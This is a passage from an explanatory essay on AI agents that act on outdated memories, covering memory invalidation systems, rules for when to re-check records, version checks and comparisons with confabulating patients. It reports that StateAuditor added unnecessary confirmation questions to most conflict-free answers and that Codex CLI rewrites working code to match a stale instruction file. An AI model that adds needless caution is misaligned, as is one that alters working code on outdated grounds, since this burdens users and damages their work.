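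Some of this weakness probably comes from GPT-4o mini. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMem with Qwen3.5-122B on a subset of their Type II episodes, it adapted its advice in 75% of cases, compared with 45% when the same model used the simplest way of handling memory. CUPMem's overall score was 80.6%. But it used about two million tokens per episode, roughly nine times as many as the simple methods. It also relies on categories that its developers defined in advance, so it may miss a change that fits none of them.

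Xiong and colleagues' own system, TRACE, waits until an agent returns to a task, then looks for events during its absence that might undermine a memory and checks each suspected conflict separately. On the subset, it scored 58.9% using a quarter as many tokens as CUPMem. On another benchmark, where updates explicitly stated what they replaced, TRACE did not consistently improve results. The extra work seems to help mainly with conflicts like the cyclist's, where the system has to infer that anything changed.

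Marking a record as invalid only helps if the rest of the system uses the mark. *StaleBench* (2026) tested Graphiti, a memory program that stores facts as a network. In one test, Graphiti correctly invalidated many records, but its search function still returned them along with the valid ones. Graphiti scored 0.35 with the results in their original order and 0.86 when the valid records came first. A better language model hardly changed the scores, because it improved neither the search nor the order of the results.

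### Passing the invalidation on

A changed fact may undermine conclusions that the agent has already drawn, as well as other facts. Concord repairs outdated file readings but does not correct plans based on them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, address this by storing links between records, so that the system can trace what depends on what. The idea goes back to the "truth maintenance" programs of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion and withdrew it when a reason failed. PACMI gives each record one of four states:

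- Active records can support answers about the present.
- Records that need verification depend on something that has changed.
- Historical records serve mainly for questions about the past.
- Superseded records state a value that newer evidence has replaced.

In Wang and colleagues' example, an agent learns that Hotel X is sold out on January 10. PACMI marks the memory this contradicts as superseded, then follows its links to the records that depend on it. A claim based on that memory now needs verification, and a decision that used the claim becomes historical. A similar record stays active if it does not depend on the superseded memory, which is an advantage over a system that invalidates whatever looks related.

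PACMI never deletes a record. For questions about the present, it ranks active records higher in the search and superseded ones lower, and for questions about the past it favors the older records. Keeping the older records would also suit the cyclist, whose leg will presumably heal. Wang and colleagues found that PACMI answered all of the questions about the past correctly, compared with only 42% for a method in which a language model rewrote outdated memories.

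PACMI made 3 errors on 300 questions, while the best alternative made 29. The entire difference came from questions with a false premise. PACMI handles these with a separate component that compares each question with the superseded records. Without this component, it made 50 errors on the 100 false-premise questions.

The links contributed much less. When Wang and colleagues turned off the step that passes invalidation along them, errors rose from 3 to 11, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). This step had little opportunity to help in the test, since each case had only six old memories and the model nearly always received the new evidence directly.

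More importantly, the links came with the test data, and every case had the same chain of two, so PACMI did not have to discover that one record depended on another. That discovery is the hard part in the cyclist's case, because people don't write down that commuting by bicycle requires two working legs.

### Checking the answer instead of the memory

CUPMem's low scores on advice suggest that a correct memory is not enough, so Sun and He check the answer itself. Such checks usually break an answer into claims and compare each with the evidence. But advice often depends on an unstated assumption. For example, a list of ideas for a weekend in Seattle can assume that the user lives there without saying so.

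Sun and He measured how often GPT-5.5 found outdated assumptions when it checked answers in this way. It found 88% of them in answers to direct questions and all of them in answers to requests with a false premise, but only 38% in open-ended advice. It did worse, at 13%, when it was given examples or told to reason step by step. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes an even less visible form of the problem, in which an answer acknowledges the user's new preference but the old one still influences the recommendations.

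Sun and He's program, StateAuditor, therefore also starts from the changes in memory. A language model lists each change with its old value, its new value and a quotation for each value. Ordinary code confirms that both quotations come from real records and that the second record is later. The program then checks whether the draft answer fits the new value, even if the draft never mentions that value, and rewrites the draft if it doesn't fit.

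The program raised Claude Sonnet 5's score on STALE from 39.5% to 73.6%. A version with the same evidence and the same number of language model calls, but without the list of changes, scored 69.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from reviewing the draft, and the list added about four points. The program did not improve the score on a harder set of 120 scenarios.

The code checks only where the quotations come from and which is later. It accepted all 290 test cases in which the later statement did not replace the earlier one, so avoiding this error depends on the language model.

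An auditor that looks for outdated assumptions may also find them where there are none. On examples without conflict, StateAuditor changed 80% of the answers, mostly by adding a question to confirm something about the user. Sun and He's graders found most of these questions unnecessary. A version that only repaired clear errors changed 3% of the answers on these examples and still scored 72.3% on STALE, which seems a much better trade-off.

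### Agents that repeated a false diagnosis

In all these cases, the old memory was once correct, but an agent can also keep relying on a memory that was never true. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) call this "memory confabulation" and cite Schnider's work as one source of the term.

One study examined Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent that fails a task writes a short explanation of what went wrong and reads it before the next attempt. The agent had to find objects in a simulated household and do things with them. The software restated the task before every attempt.

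Dixit and colleagues analyzed existing logs of an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent had failed 50 tasks at least once, and in 16 of these, at least half of its later explanations were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 explanations from these 16 tasks named the object that the task was about. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its explanations were about a tomato and a microwave.

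The agent had the correct task in its context every time but kept working from its own false account of it. On the surface, this resembles the behavior of patients who cannot give up an expectation that repeatedly proves wrong.

To find out whether the false explanations caused the failures, Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks again and erased the agent's memory before each attempt. The agent solved two tasks on its first attempt; with the memory, they had taken seven and eight attempts. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, so bad memories cannot have been its only problem.

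Even the comparison with the original runs is unclear, because the paper's results conflict. It lists the number of attempts the agent needed to solve each of the 16 tasks with the false memories. These range from 2 to 14, and 12 of them are ten or fewer. But the paper also says that the agent solved none of the tasks within ten attempts. If the list is right, the agent did better on most of these tasks with its false memories than with none.

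GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model. When Dixit and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o mini, which is newer but still far behind current models, all 142 explanations named the right object. The agent still solved only two of the 16 tasks.

To fix this, the researchers had software extract the failed actions from the log, so the agent no longer had to find them itself. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the share of explanations that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. But the new prompt also repeated the task just before the agent wrote its explanation, which could account for much of the rise.

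Most of these memories are closer to "confabulation" in the usual AI sense than to stale records, because the agent had never had a task with a tomato to remember. The difference is that the agent stored its invention and relied on it again. One case comes closer than the others to taking the past for the present. In its first three attempts at a task with a mug and a desk lamp, the agent followed a search route from an earlier room layout. Erasing its memory did not help it solve this task, but showing it exactly which actions had failed did.

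## Deciding when to check again

An agent that learns a user has broken a leg has reason to doubt its record of how the user commutes. Often, though, the user returns after a pause with nothing changed in the context, and the agent has only the elapsed time to help it decide whether to check a price or a file again. Some systems avoid the decision by refreshing every file before each output, but doing the same for web pages or a supplier's prices would be slow and expensive.

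### What people expect after a pause

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces TicToc, a test of whether agents check again when people think they should. Its 76 scenarios range from airline baggage rules, which rarely change, to stock market orders, which can change within seconds. In each conversation, the agent uses a tool to look something up or book something, and the user later asks a question that the old result would answer.

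The researchers made three versions of each of 1,864 conversations, each with a different pause before the last question. The pauses were about three minutes, three days and three months for conversations about baggage rules, and about three seconds, three minutes and three hours for those about the stock market. At least five people judged whether the agent in each version should call the tool again or answer directly. The researchers kept the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict and gave them to 18 models.

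A model's score is the average of how often it called the tool when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when they preferred that. A model that always checks, never checks, or guesses when to check scores 50%.

Without timestamps, the best model scored just above 55%, since the three versions of a conversation looked identical. With a date and time on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often with timestamps, including when people thought a call was unnecessary. Stating the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", helped only a few models, by at most four points. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the pauses were of similar length, as if they judged the age of a result by the number of messages since.

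One cause may be that the Qwen3 models rarely considered time. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts they wrote before answering contained a timestamp, and only 9% to 16% contained any word about time, such as "date" or "hour". Earlier studies found that language models can reason about time quite well when a question is explicitly about it, but these questions were about baggage or share prices.

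A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the other models. Further training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small models on people's choices in 50 of the scenarios, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

The models are now old, and the test measures agreement with people, who may check too much or too little. The conversations weren't based on real baggage rules or share prices, so the results don't show how often the models' answers would have been wrong.

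### Models that know the date but do not use it

*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a different problem in newer models. In its test conversations, written in Chinese, a user books an appointment, such as a health check on May 6, and the agent's notes list how to prepare for it. The user returns on June 5 and asks how to plan the evening. The agent can call a clock, and it should realize that the appointment has passed and that nobody has recorded whether the user went.

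The table shows what four models did when the user returned one or four months after the appointment. The last column leaves out answers that could not be clearly classified.

| Model | Called the clock | Called it but treated the appointment as still ahead |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 of 28 | 20 of 24 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 25 of 28 | 19 of 23 |
| hy3 | 25 of 28 | 3 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 28 of 28 | 0 of 21 |

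A fifth model never called the clock in these cases and nearly always treated the appointment as still ahead.

The first two models had usually identified the date as past. Across three versions of the test, Su and colleagues found 120 answers that treated the appointment as upcoming, and in 116 of them the model had written in its reasoning that the date was over. One such answer told the user to copy down the details for May 6 and try again tomorrow. The notes contained an earlier plan to rest "tonight" and continue the next day, and the researchers suspect that models read "tonight" as the evening of the user's return.

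Putting the current date in the user's message reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 cases. When software compared the dates and told the model that the appointment had passed, the error fell from 73 of 123 cases to none. But about half of those answers used wording associated with a completed appointment, although the user might have missed the appointment. The word search behind this count also caught cautious phrasing, so the share of answers that assumed the user had attended is probably lower.

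The difference between DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash suggests the problem may not last, and the test did not include the strongest current models. But until a developer has tested a particular model, it seems safer to have software compare the dates.

### Elapsed time as a separate input

*ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan et al., 2026) tested feeding the elapsed time directly into a model's internal activity instead of writing it in the text. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, read a description of a situation, such as a stored web page that stays valid for an hour, and chose one of four actions, such as reusing the page or fetching it again. The researchers trained only small added components and left the original model unchanged.

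The model evidently used the elapsed time to decide. It chose correctly in 93% of cases when given the true time, compared with 55% when given no time. When it was given the time from another example, accuracy fell to 33%, mostly because the model chose the action that would have been right for the false time.

But a similar model trained with ordinary written timestamps reached 99%. The untrained model scored 37%, with or without a written timestamp. The training therefore seems to have mattered more than how the model received the time, which agrees with the TicToc results. The separate input also worked poorly for deciding whether a usage limit had reset, a kind of decision that appeared in training only in combination with others.

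Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code for simple expiry checks because it is more transparent and reliable. But such code needs an expiry time, and most prices and files don't come with one.

### A simple rule

Suppose that a record changes at random moments, at an average rate of *r* changes per minute. Divide the *t* minutes since the agent last looked into *n* very short intervals. The chance of a change in each is about *rt*/*n*, so the chance that none of them contains a change is (1 − *rt*/*n*)<sup>*n*</sup>. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The chance that the record is out of date is therefore

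P(out of date) = 1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used this formula for search engines, which have to decide when to refresh their copies of web pages. They report that it fit well with the changes they observed on 270 websites over more than four months. According to *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), random change of this kind is still the most common assumption in the field.

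If acting on an outdated record causes a loss *L*, and a check costs *c*, then checking pays when

*L* × (1 − e<sup>−*rt*</sup>) > *c*

Suppose an agent saw a price and a file five minutes ago. An error with either would cost 20, and a check costs 0.01.

| Record | Average time between changes | Chance that it is out of date | Expected loss without a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
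| Price | 10 minutes | 1 − e<sup>−5/10</sup> = 39% | 7.87 | Yes |
| File | 30 days (43,200 minutes) | 1 − e<sup>−5/43,200</sup> = 0.012% | 0.0023 | No |

Checking becomes worthwhile once a memory is older than −ln(1 − *c*/*L*)/*r*. This is about 22 minutes for the file and 0.3 seconds for the price, so in practice the agent should check the price every time before relying on it.

Whether to check again depends on the loss from an error as much as on the record. The agent should check the file even after five minutes if an error would cause a loss of more than about 86. It can use the five-minute-old price, despite the 39% chance that it is wrong, if an error would cause a loss of less than about 0.025. An agent that rates its memories only by how reliable they seem would not take these losses into account.

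### When the rule misleads

Many changes don't happen at random. If a shop updates its prices every midnight, a price from 11:58 p.m. is probably wrong at 12:03 a.m., while a price from 12:03 a.m. stays correct for the rest of the day. The formula would give both prices the same 0.35% chance of being out of date after five minutes. People also tend to edit files in bursts, so a file that changed two minutes ago is more likely than usual to change again soon. For an appointment, the agent knows the date, so it doesn't need to estimate a probability.

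The rule also requires a reasonable estimate of how often the record changes. *ERRAND* tested a schedule based on assumed rates in a simulated world. The agent succeeded in 68.3% of the relevant steps when the assumed rates were roughly right, but in 46.7% when the true rates had moved far from them. The estimate should count only changes to the information the agent needs. One line of a file, for example, may change far less often than the file as a whole.

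Some values change back. Suppose a road closes after ten minutes on average and reopens after another ten. An hour after the agent saw it open, the chance that the record is wrong is about 50%, because the road has probably closed and reopened several times. The formula gives 99.8% because it ignores reopenings. *ERRAND*'s method allows for such returns, and treating every change as permanent lowered its success rate by five percentage points.

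Finally, the rule assumes that a check gives the right answer and that the agent will act either way. But some search services answer from saved copies, so a check can confirm an outdated value, and sometimes the agent could decline to act. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) analyzes both complications using the example of a customer's address stored sixty days ago. The agent might use the address unchecked to send routine documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

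Suppose there is a 28% chance that the address is wrong, a check gives the right answer 95% of the time, and declining to ship costs $50. The chance that the address is wrong falls to 2% if the check confirms it and rises to 88% if the check contradicts it.

- If a wrong delivery would cost $40, the agent should ship without checking. Even after a bad result the expected loss would be about $35, which is less than the cost of declining.
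- If a wrong delivery would cost $1,000, the check is useful. After a good result the expected loss is about $20 and the agent should ship, and after a bad one it should decline.
- If a wrong delivery would cost $10,000, the agent should decline without checking, because even a good result would leave an expected loss of about $200.

In every case, the check is worth making only if its result could change what the agent does. An agent that always checks before expensive actions would waste the check in the last case, unless a more reliable check were available.

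Wang and colleagues built a program on this principle and tested it on 640 simulated cases. In many of them, something had changed since the agent stored its memories. By the researchers' measure, the program allowed every safe action and no harmful ones. A fixed policy with the same information did equally well but used about 50% more resources on checks. In a second environment, the program also used fewer resources on checks, but it blocked a few more safe actions and completed slightly fewer tasks.

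### Which record to check

An agent with many old records rarely has time to check them all. In *ERRAND*'s simulated world, every check took an action that the agent could have used for its tasks. The agent started with 26 pieces of information, all initially correct. When it made no checks, it succeeded in 86% of the steps that relied on information that was still correct, and in 6% of those that relied on information that had changed.

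*ERRAND*'s method estimates how much each check would gain per action and performs it only if the gain exceeds a minimum, which rises when few checks are left. Records that are in real doubt and often used get the highest priority. The agent uses records that are almost certainly right and stops using those that are almost certainly wrong, without checking them. With an allowance of 12 checks per 100 steps, the method achieved a success rate of 71.9%, compared with 61.9% for a policy of checking whenever there was any doubt. Without a limit, the second policy used 71% of all steps for checks and still did worse.

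The method would also have avoided the rejected oil bomb order. In the paired run, the agent did not check the fuse early, but it came across the new requirement at step 690 while checking something else nearby, and completed the order at step 722. This was partly luck, but an agent that notices what it passes makes many checks without taking extra steps.

*Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2020) explains that when a search engine can refresh only a limited number of pages, the best policy may be to ignore those that change most often. A fresh copy of such a page is out of date again almost at once, so refreshing other pages does more good. This reasoning applies to copies that a system keeps for later use, and doesn't justify paying a volatile price without checking it just beforehand.

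Language models choose poorly what to check when they can make only a few checks. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six notes from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two before making a business decision. One note prohibited reusing a discount, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up this note's source in about a fifth of cases, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated prohibition.

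The models could interpret the newer record correctly when they received it. When the software used one of the two checks on the prohibition, the number of decisions that agreed with the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models showed the same pattern.

In Nakayashiki's earlier work, agents mostly checked the notes that supported their existing plan. They may see little reason to check a prohibition that seems settled. Showing the date of the latest source record beside each note did not clearly help, even though the dates showed that newer records existed. Adding one sentence that told the agent to prefer checking notes that limit an option it is considering helped nearly as much as choosing the right note for it. When agents had four checks instead of two, they looked up the prohibition in 89% of cases without any such advice.

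### Between the check and the action

Even an agent that checks at the right time acts a little later. Suppose it finds three o'clock free on a calendar and then takes two seconds to compose the booking. A colleague can take the slot in that time.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between the agent's check and its action. They tried three remedies with GPT-4o. One rewrote the user's request to encourage checking immediately before acting, another monitored the agent's plans for risky pairs of steps, and the third merged such pairs into a single tool, so that the model didn't produce text between them. Merging cut the average gap between check and action from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. Together, the remedies reduced the share of runs with this weakness from 12% to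 8%.

The 12% is hard to reconcile with the researchers' own finding that 55 of the agent's 66 plans had the weakness. It probably counts only the runs that the monitor flagged, which would leave out most of the weak plans. The monitor detected just 14% of those 55 plans, or about 8, which is about 12% of 66.

For the price that changes every ten minutes, even a gap of 1.77 seconds leaves an expected loss of about 0.06, six times the cost of a check. Checking again would not help, because the same gap would follow the new check. With the merged tool, the expected loss falls to about 0.003.

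The gap matters even more for agents that operate a screen. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) describes a task in which an agent must click on a moving balloon. The agent picks the correct position for the image it saw, but the balloon has moved by the time it clicks. One agent succeeded in 96% of cases when the chance to respond stayed open while it computed, and in 29% when it did not. Locating the target in an updated image just before the click raised success in the balloon task from 0% to 100%.

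### Refusing an outdated write

Programmers solved much of this problem long before AI agents existed. They give each record a version number or a digital fingerprint, and a program must send back the one it read when it tries to change the record. If the record has changed since then, the system rejects the write.

On the web, a program can attach a condition called If-Match to its request. If the resource has changed, the server rejects the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed", according to http.dev's *HTTP Conditional Requests*. According to the web standard that Fielding edited, this is meant to prevent "lost updates", in which one program accidentally overwrites another's work. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes the same protection for an agent's stored notes. If the note's fingerprint no longer matches, the agent has to read the note again and retry.

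A refusal is more useful to an agent if it includes the new content. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes STORM, a system in which several agents edit the same files. When STORM rejects an edit, it returns the current file and the differences from what the agent last read. It also briefly reserves the file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits.

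An ordinary version check covers only the record the agent is changing. Suppose the agent reads a price list and then writes an order. The write goes through as long as nobody else has changed the order, even if the price list has changed in the meantime. *S-Bus* (2026) prevents this by logging what each agent reads and refusing a write if any related record it read has since changed.

Checking for any change can be too strict. If someone has only corrected a spelling mistake in the price list, the order is still fine. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) compares checks for any change with checks of the specific condition an action depends on. For the order, that condition might be that the sensor still costs no more than $40. Such a check lets harmless changes through, but someone has to state the right condition. If the order also depends on the delivery date, it needs a condition for that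 too.

These safeguards work only if the other system supports them. In the shopping pilot, for example, an agent could not make its order conditional on the price it had seen without a signed offer from the merchant. A version check also does not protect a user who only asks what something costs, because the agent sends no write that the system could reject.

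## How far the comparison between patients and agents holds

A version check rejects an outdated order no matter why the agent relied on the old price. But the comparison with Schnider's patients depends on the reason, because agents get out of date in several ways, and some of them are nothing like confabulation.

### Three different errors

On Friday, the purchasing agent works out a budget using a sensor price of $40, although the supplier raised the price to $55 on Thursday. This could have happened in three ways:

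- The agent never observed the change. Its context contains $40 and no other price.
- The agent observed the change, but the old value won. It looked up the price on Friday morning, so its context contains both $40 and $55, and when it needs the price it produces $40.
- The agent recognized the change but did not apply it. If someone asks, it answers that the sensor now costs $55, yet its budget assumes $40.

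Someone can identify an unobserved change from the log alone, because the new price does not appear in it. They have to ask the agent directly to find out whether it has recognized a change, preferably in a copy of the conversation, since the question might correct the error. For this reason, *STALE* sends each of its three questions in a separate call.

Some cases are hard to classify. Claude Code detected that the instruction file and the code disagreed, but it treated the code as wrong when the instruction file was out of date. An agent that reads a price in March and relies on it in June hasn't observed any change, but the date should have led it to question the price.

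To decide which of these errors resemble the patients', it helps to ask whether a careful person with the same information would have made the same mistake. Anyone who had read the shop's old shipping rule and had no hint of a change would have given the same wrong answer as Liu and colleagues' agent, so that error was ordinary ignorance. The mistake about the March price was carelessness, which is also common in healthy people. The lawyer, however, had plenty of evidence in front of her that she was in hospital.

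An agent that recognizes a change but fails to act on it is more like a healthy person who knows that his office has moved, and drives to the old address out of habit, than like a confabulating patient. In Su and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually wrote in its reasoning that the date of the appointment had passed, but then treated the appointment as still ahead. The man in Berne admitted that the view did not look like Bordeaux, but still believed he was in Bordeaux. Nothing suggests that the psychiatrist knew there was no reception and prepared for it anyway.

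The best candidates for comparison are therefore the cases in which the model has the new value in its context but uses the old one. Schnider's group would probably exclude many of these, because the question may have prompted the error. In *STALE*, models do worst when the user's request assumes the old situation still holds, which prompts the error about as strongly as a request can. Those failures are closer to momentary confabulation. The requests for advice, which mention neither the old situation nor the new one, make a fairer comparison.

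### Where the two failures agree and differ

Confabulating patients mostly act on old facts about their lives, much as agents act on outdated memories. But an agent's outdated record was by definition once true, while a patient's false reality can come from a conversation five minutes earlier.

Both patients and agents also seem to take in the newer information. The four-run picture test suggested that confabulating patients register new pictures about as well as other amnesic patients but fail to suppress old ones. *Lost with a Map* (2026) found that, in conversations with language models, both current and outdated values remain accessible where they first appeared in the text. When the researchers kept eight models from attending to the passage that introduced a relevant value, the share of correct values fell from roughly 47–60% to 20–24%. Blocking other passages of the same length made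 almost no difference. The models could still tell that the conversation had covered, say, a price, so the loss mainly affected which value they gave.

But the tasks differ, which weakens the comparison. The picture test has only one guitar, and the patient has to sense whether it belongs to the current run. A model that reads a stream of updates has to choose among several answers to the same question, and it can return an old one simply because there are many of them. This is proactive interference, which also affects healthy people. An agent that sometimes returns an old value may therefore be more like a healthy person with too much to remember than like a confabulating patient.

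Patients and agents differ most in how they react to contradiction. The lawyer fitted each new fact into her court case, while agents mostly accept a new fact when a tool returns it. In Liu and colleagues' test, GLM 5.2 was nearly always right once it had reopened the changed file. Codex CLI tends to rewrite working code to match an outdated instruction file, which looks more like the lawyer's reasoning because it changes the evidence to fit the belief. But it was following what it had received as an instruction, and one added sentence from the user stopped the rewriting. Patients can keep their false belief even though doctors and relatives tell them every day that they are in hospital.

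GLM-5.3-Flash attempted an impossible transfer of goods twice, probably because it forgot between attempts that the transfer was impossible, as an amnesic patient would. The repetition resembles a failure of extinction, but that explanation is less likely because the model corrected itself at once both times.

Conviction is hard to compare between patients and agents. A patient who packs a suitcase shows what he believes, but an agent will usually order sensors when its user tells it to, so the order is little evidence of how strong any conviction about the price is. The agent's wrong answers about changed values almost never express doubt, but that is equally weak evidence, because models write most things in the same confident tone.

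The patients' errors are also connected. The lawyer was wrong about the building, her visitor and her duties, and one false belief about her situation explained all three errors. An agent that uses an old price can be right about the date, the user, the project and every other price. An agent that starts a session without any notes lacks information about all of these, but in that respect it resembles Clive Wearing more than the lawyer. Bradley (2013), in *Dynamic Beliefs and the Passage of Time*, mentions Wearing as a man whose memory lasts less than five minutes. If someone tells him that it is raining, he believes it and can repeat it, but soon forgets it. The lawyer did remember her past, but she mistook it for the present.

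Patients and agents differ in how long a single false belief can last. An agent usually drops a false belief about a file when it sees the current version, while a patient can keep a false belief through weeks of looking at a hospital ward. Recovery in a patient takes weeks or months and restores the ability to tell what is current. The equivalent in an agent would be further training, such as the training that greatly improved five small models in Cheng and colleagues' study. Rereading a file is not equivalent, because it corrects one belief and leaves the model just as likely to make the same mistake later.

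### Is there a filter in the model?

If agents made these errors for the same reason as the patients, we would expect a well-functioning model to contain something like Schnider's filter and a badly functioning one to lack it. Searching for such a filter is partly speculative, especially because Schnider lists what qualifies a real-world memory as belonging to the present as an unanswered question.

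In a model, "early" can mean early in the text, when the model reads the new price, or early in the computation of an answer. A model computes each output in a series of stages called layers, and an early filter might work in the first of these.

The design of standard language models makes it hard for a filter to mark the old price when the new one arrives. Each position in the text draws only on the text before it, so reading the new price can't change what the model stored for the old one. The model could still store a note about the old price along with the new one, but *STALE* found little sign of this in two Qwen3.5 models. When they processed the conversation with the new evidence, they paid little attention to the earlier conversation that it undermined. They attended to the two conversations mostly when the question came, and correct advice tended to go with relatively more attention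 to the new one. The analysis used at most 20 cases per group and shows only a correlation, but it suggests that the models processed the conflict mainly when answering.

The choice between the old and current values also seems to happen late in the computation of an answer. Guo and colleagues took runs in which Qwen2.5-7B had given an old value and replaced parts of its internal activity with the corresponding parts from successful runs. Replacing late-layer activity largely restored the preference for the current value, while replacing activity in early and middle layers had almost no effect.

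An early repair did not last, either. In Pythia-160M, the researchers changed how the model retrieves the updated value when processing later text. This corrected 93% of the failures when the question followed immediately, but only 9% of the same failures when the rest of the conversation came first, including another mention of the old value. A single check when the update arrives would apparently not protect such a model from later reminders of the old value.

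These results do not correspond closely to the brain. Even a late layer runs before the model produces a word, and there is no principled way to convert layers into milliseconds. But the results are evidence against the idea that these models contain an early filter that has broken down.

Models can suppress information, though. Xie argues that standard attention has no mechanism for selective inhibition, because every stored entry takes part in every calculation. That is true of the attention weights, but an attention head can use the information it retrieves to make an answer less likely. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified heads that do this in models with 160 million to one billion parameters. Suppose a sentence mentions Anna and Tom, then says that Tom gave something to someone, but stops before the recipient's name. The next name should be Anna. Early in training, the models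 tend to repeat "Tom" and do worse than chance. Later, some heads learn to attend to the second "Tom" and make the model less likely to repeat it.

These heads suppress a name because the sentence has already used it in another role, and nothing in the task is out of date. But they show that ordinary training can produce suppression. Stronger models could conceivably have learned to suppress superseded values in a similar way, which might help explain why GPT-5 made no errors with 256 old identifiers. No one has shown this, and GPT-5's longer written reasoning could explain the result just as well.

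The closest thing to a signal for "no longer true" has been found for facts a model learned in training. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models 3,511 questions about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year. They then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to detect facts that had changed since the model's training. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier gave the changed one a higher score in 83% to 95% of cases, depending on the model. Methods for detecting uncertainty or falsehood did little better than chance. A model's internal states can evidently carry information about whether a fact is out of date, separate from the model's uncertainty about it.

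A second classifier distinguished outdated names, such as a football club's former coach, from invented ones. So what writers on AI call confabulation differs inside the model from recalling something that used to be true, even when the two kinds of answer look equally confident.

This resembles Schnider's proposal in that the signal concerns whether a fact still holds, not whether it was ever true. But in normal use the signal seems too weak to affect the answer, and it affected the answer only when the researchers amplified it. A model can't have learned about a change that happened after its training, so the signal may be an estimate of how likely that kind of fact is to have changed by the year in the question. Elbadry and colleagues did not test whether a model has a similar signal for a price it read an hour ago.

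Developers have built their own filters, such as CUPMem and Xie's SleepGate. Both compare contents, whereas Schnider's filter is supposed to act before the person recognizes the content. SleepGate also relies on how similar two entries are. This is a crude criterion, because a later entry that repeats a price is even more similar to the earlier entry than one that changes it.

### Why a date is not enough

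Engineers' simpler proposal is to put a date on every memory. If the agent's note gave the price as $40 at noon on Monday, the agent could presumably judge whether that price was out of date.

If that dated note is true, it stays true. The belief that the price is $40 was true on Monday but false on Friday, and the agent needs a belief about the current price to write a budget.

The philosopher John Perry's 1979 paper *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* describes a professor who wants to be on time for a department meeting and correctly believes that it starts at noon. At noon he is sitting motionless in his office, then suddenly gets up and goes. He moves because he has come to believe that the meeting starts now. His belief that it starts at noon can't explain why he moved then, because he had held it all along.

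Perry calls beliefs about who one is, where one is and what time it is "locating beliefs", and argues that no amount of other information can replace them. Two lost campers may agree with every sentence in a guidebook and still disagree about which lake they are standing beside. Similarly, two agents with identical dated notes could act differently because one believes it is Monday afternoon and the other believes it is Friday.

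To get from the note to the budget, the agent has to reason roughly as follows:

1. At noon on Monday, the price was $40.
2. It is now Friday afternoon.
3. Prices like this one usually last longer than four days.
4. So the price is probably still $40.

The note contains only the first line. The second line requires a clock, and the third requires some knowledge of prices. The professor needs only the clock, because the time of his meeting is fixed. In this example, the reasoning is sensible but the conclusion is false.

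People make the second step almost without noticing. Bradley points out that some beliefs have to change without any new evidence. If you believe on Sunday that it is Sunday, and a day later that it is Monday, you haven't changed your mind about anything. Following Perry, he distinguishes a belief's content, which can stay the same, from its role in guiding action, which depends on who holds it and when. An agent's context doesn't change between two messages, however long the pause. Its beliefs keep their content, but their role doesn't adjust unless the software supplies the time and the model uses it.

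### Rip Van Winkle

Philosophers have discussed what happens when this adjustment goes wrong. In the American story, Rip Van Winkle sleeps for 20 years and thinks he has slept for one night. If he fell asleep believing "Today is a nice day", he will wake up thinking "Yesterday was a nice day", which may well be false.

Bozickovic (2015) explains in *Belief Retention* that the philosopher David Kaplan used this case against a natural account of how people keep a belief, which says that they replace "today" with "yesterday" as time passes. On that account, Rip has lost his original belief, because "yesterday" now refers to a different day. Kaplan found this strange, since Rip seems to remember the nice day quite well. Gareth Evans accepted the conclusion and held that someone who loses track of time can lose such a belief while thinking he still has it.

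Perry sides with Kaplan on this point. In *Rip Van Winkle and Other Characters*, he argues that it is "remarkably easy to retain a belief". According to Bozickovic (2005), in *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?*, Perry's reason is that Rip can think of the day in other ways, such as "the day I remember" or "the day I acquired this belief". These still refer to the right day when "yesterday" does not.

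An agent's note has a similar fallback if it links to the original search result, because "the price in that result" still refers to Monday's price even if the note has no date. A summary that reads "the sensor costs $40" has no fallback if the original result has been deleted. But Bozickovic objects that Rip has no reason to use the fallback as long as he thinks "yesterday" is correct. Likewise, an agent has no reason to follow the link until something makes it doubt the price.

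Bozickovic also discusses a man who thinks at 11:58 p.m. that it is a nice day and three minutes later doesn't know whether midnight has passed, so he can't tell whether that day is today or yesterday. He surely still believes that the day was nice. An agent without a clock could likewise keep what it learned by writing "the price was $40 when I looked", without claiming anything about the current price.

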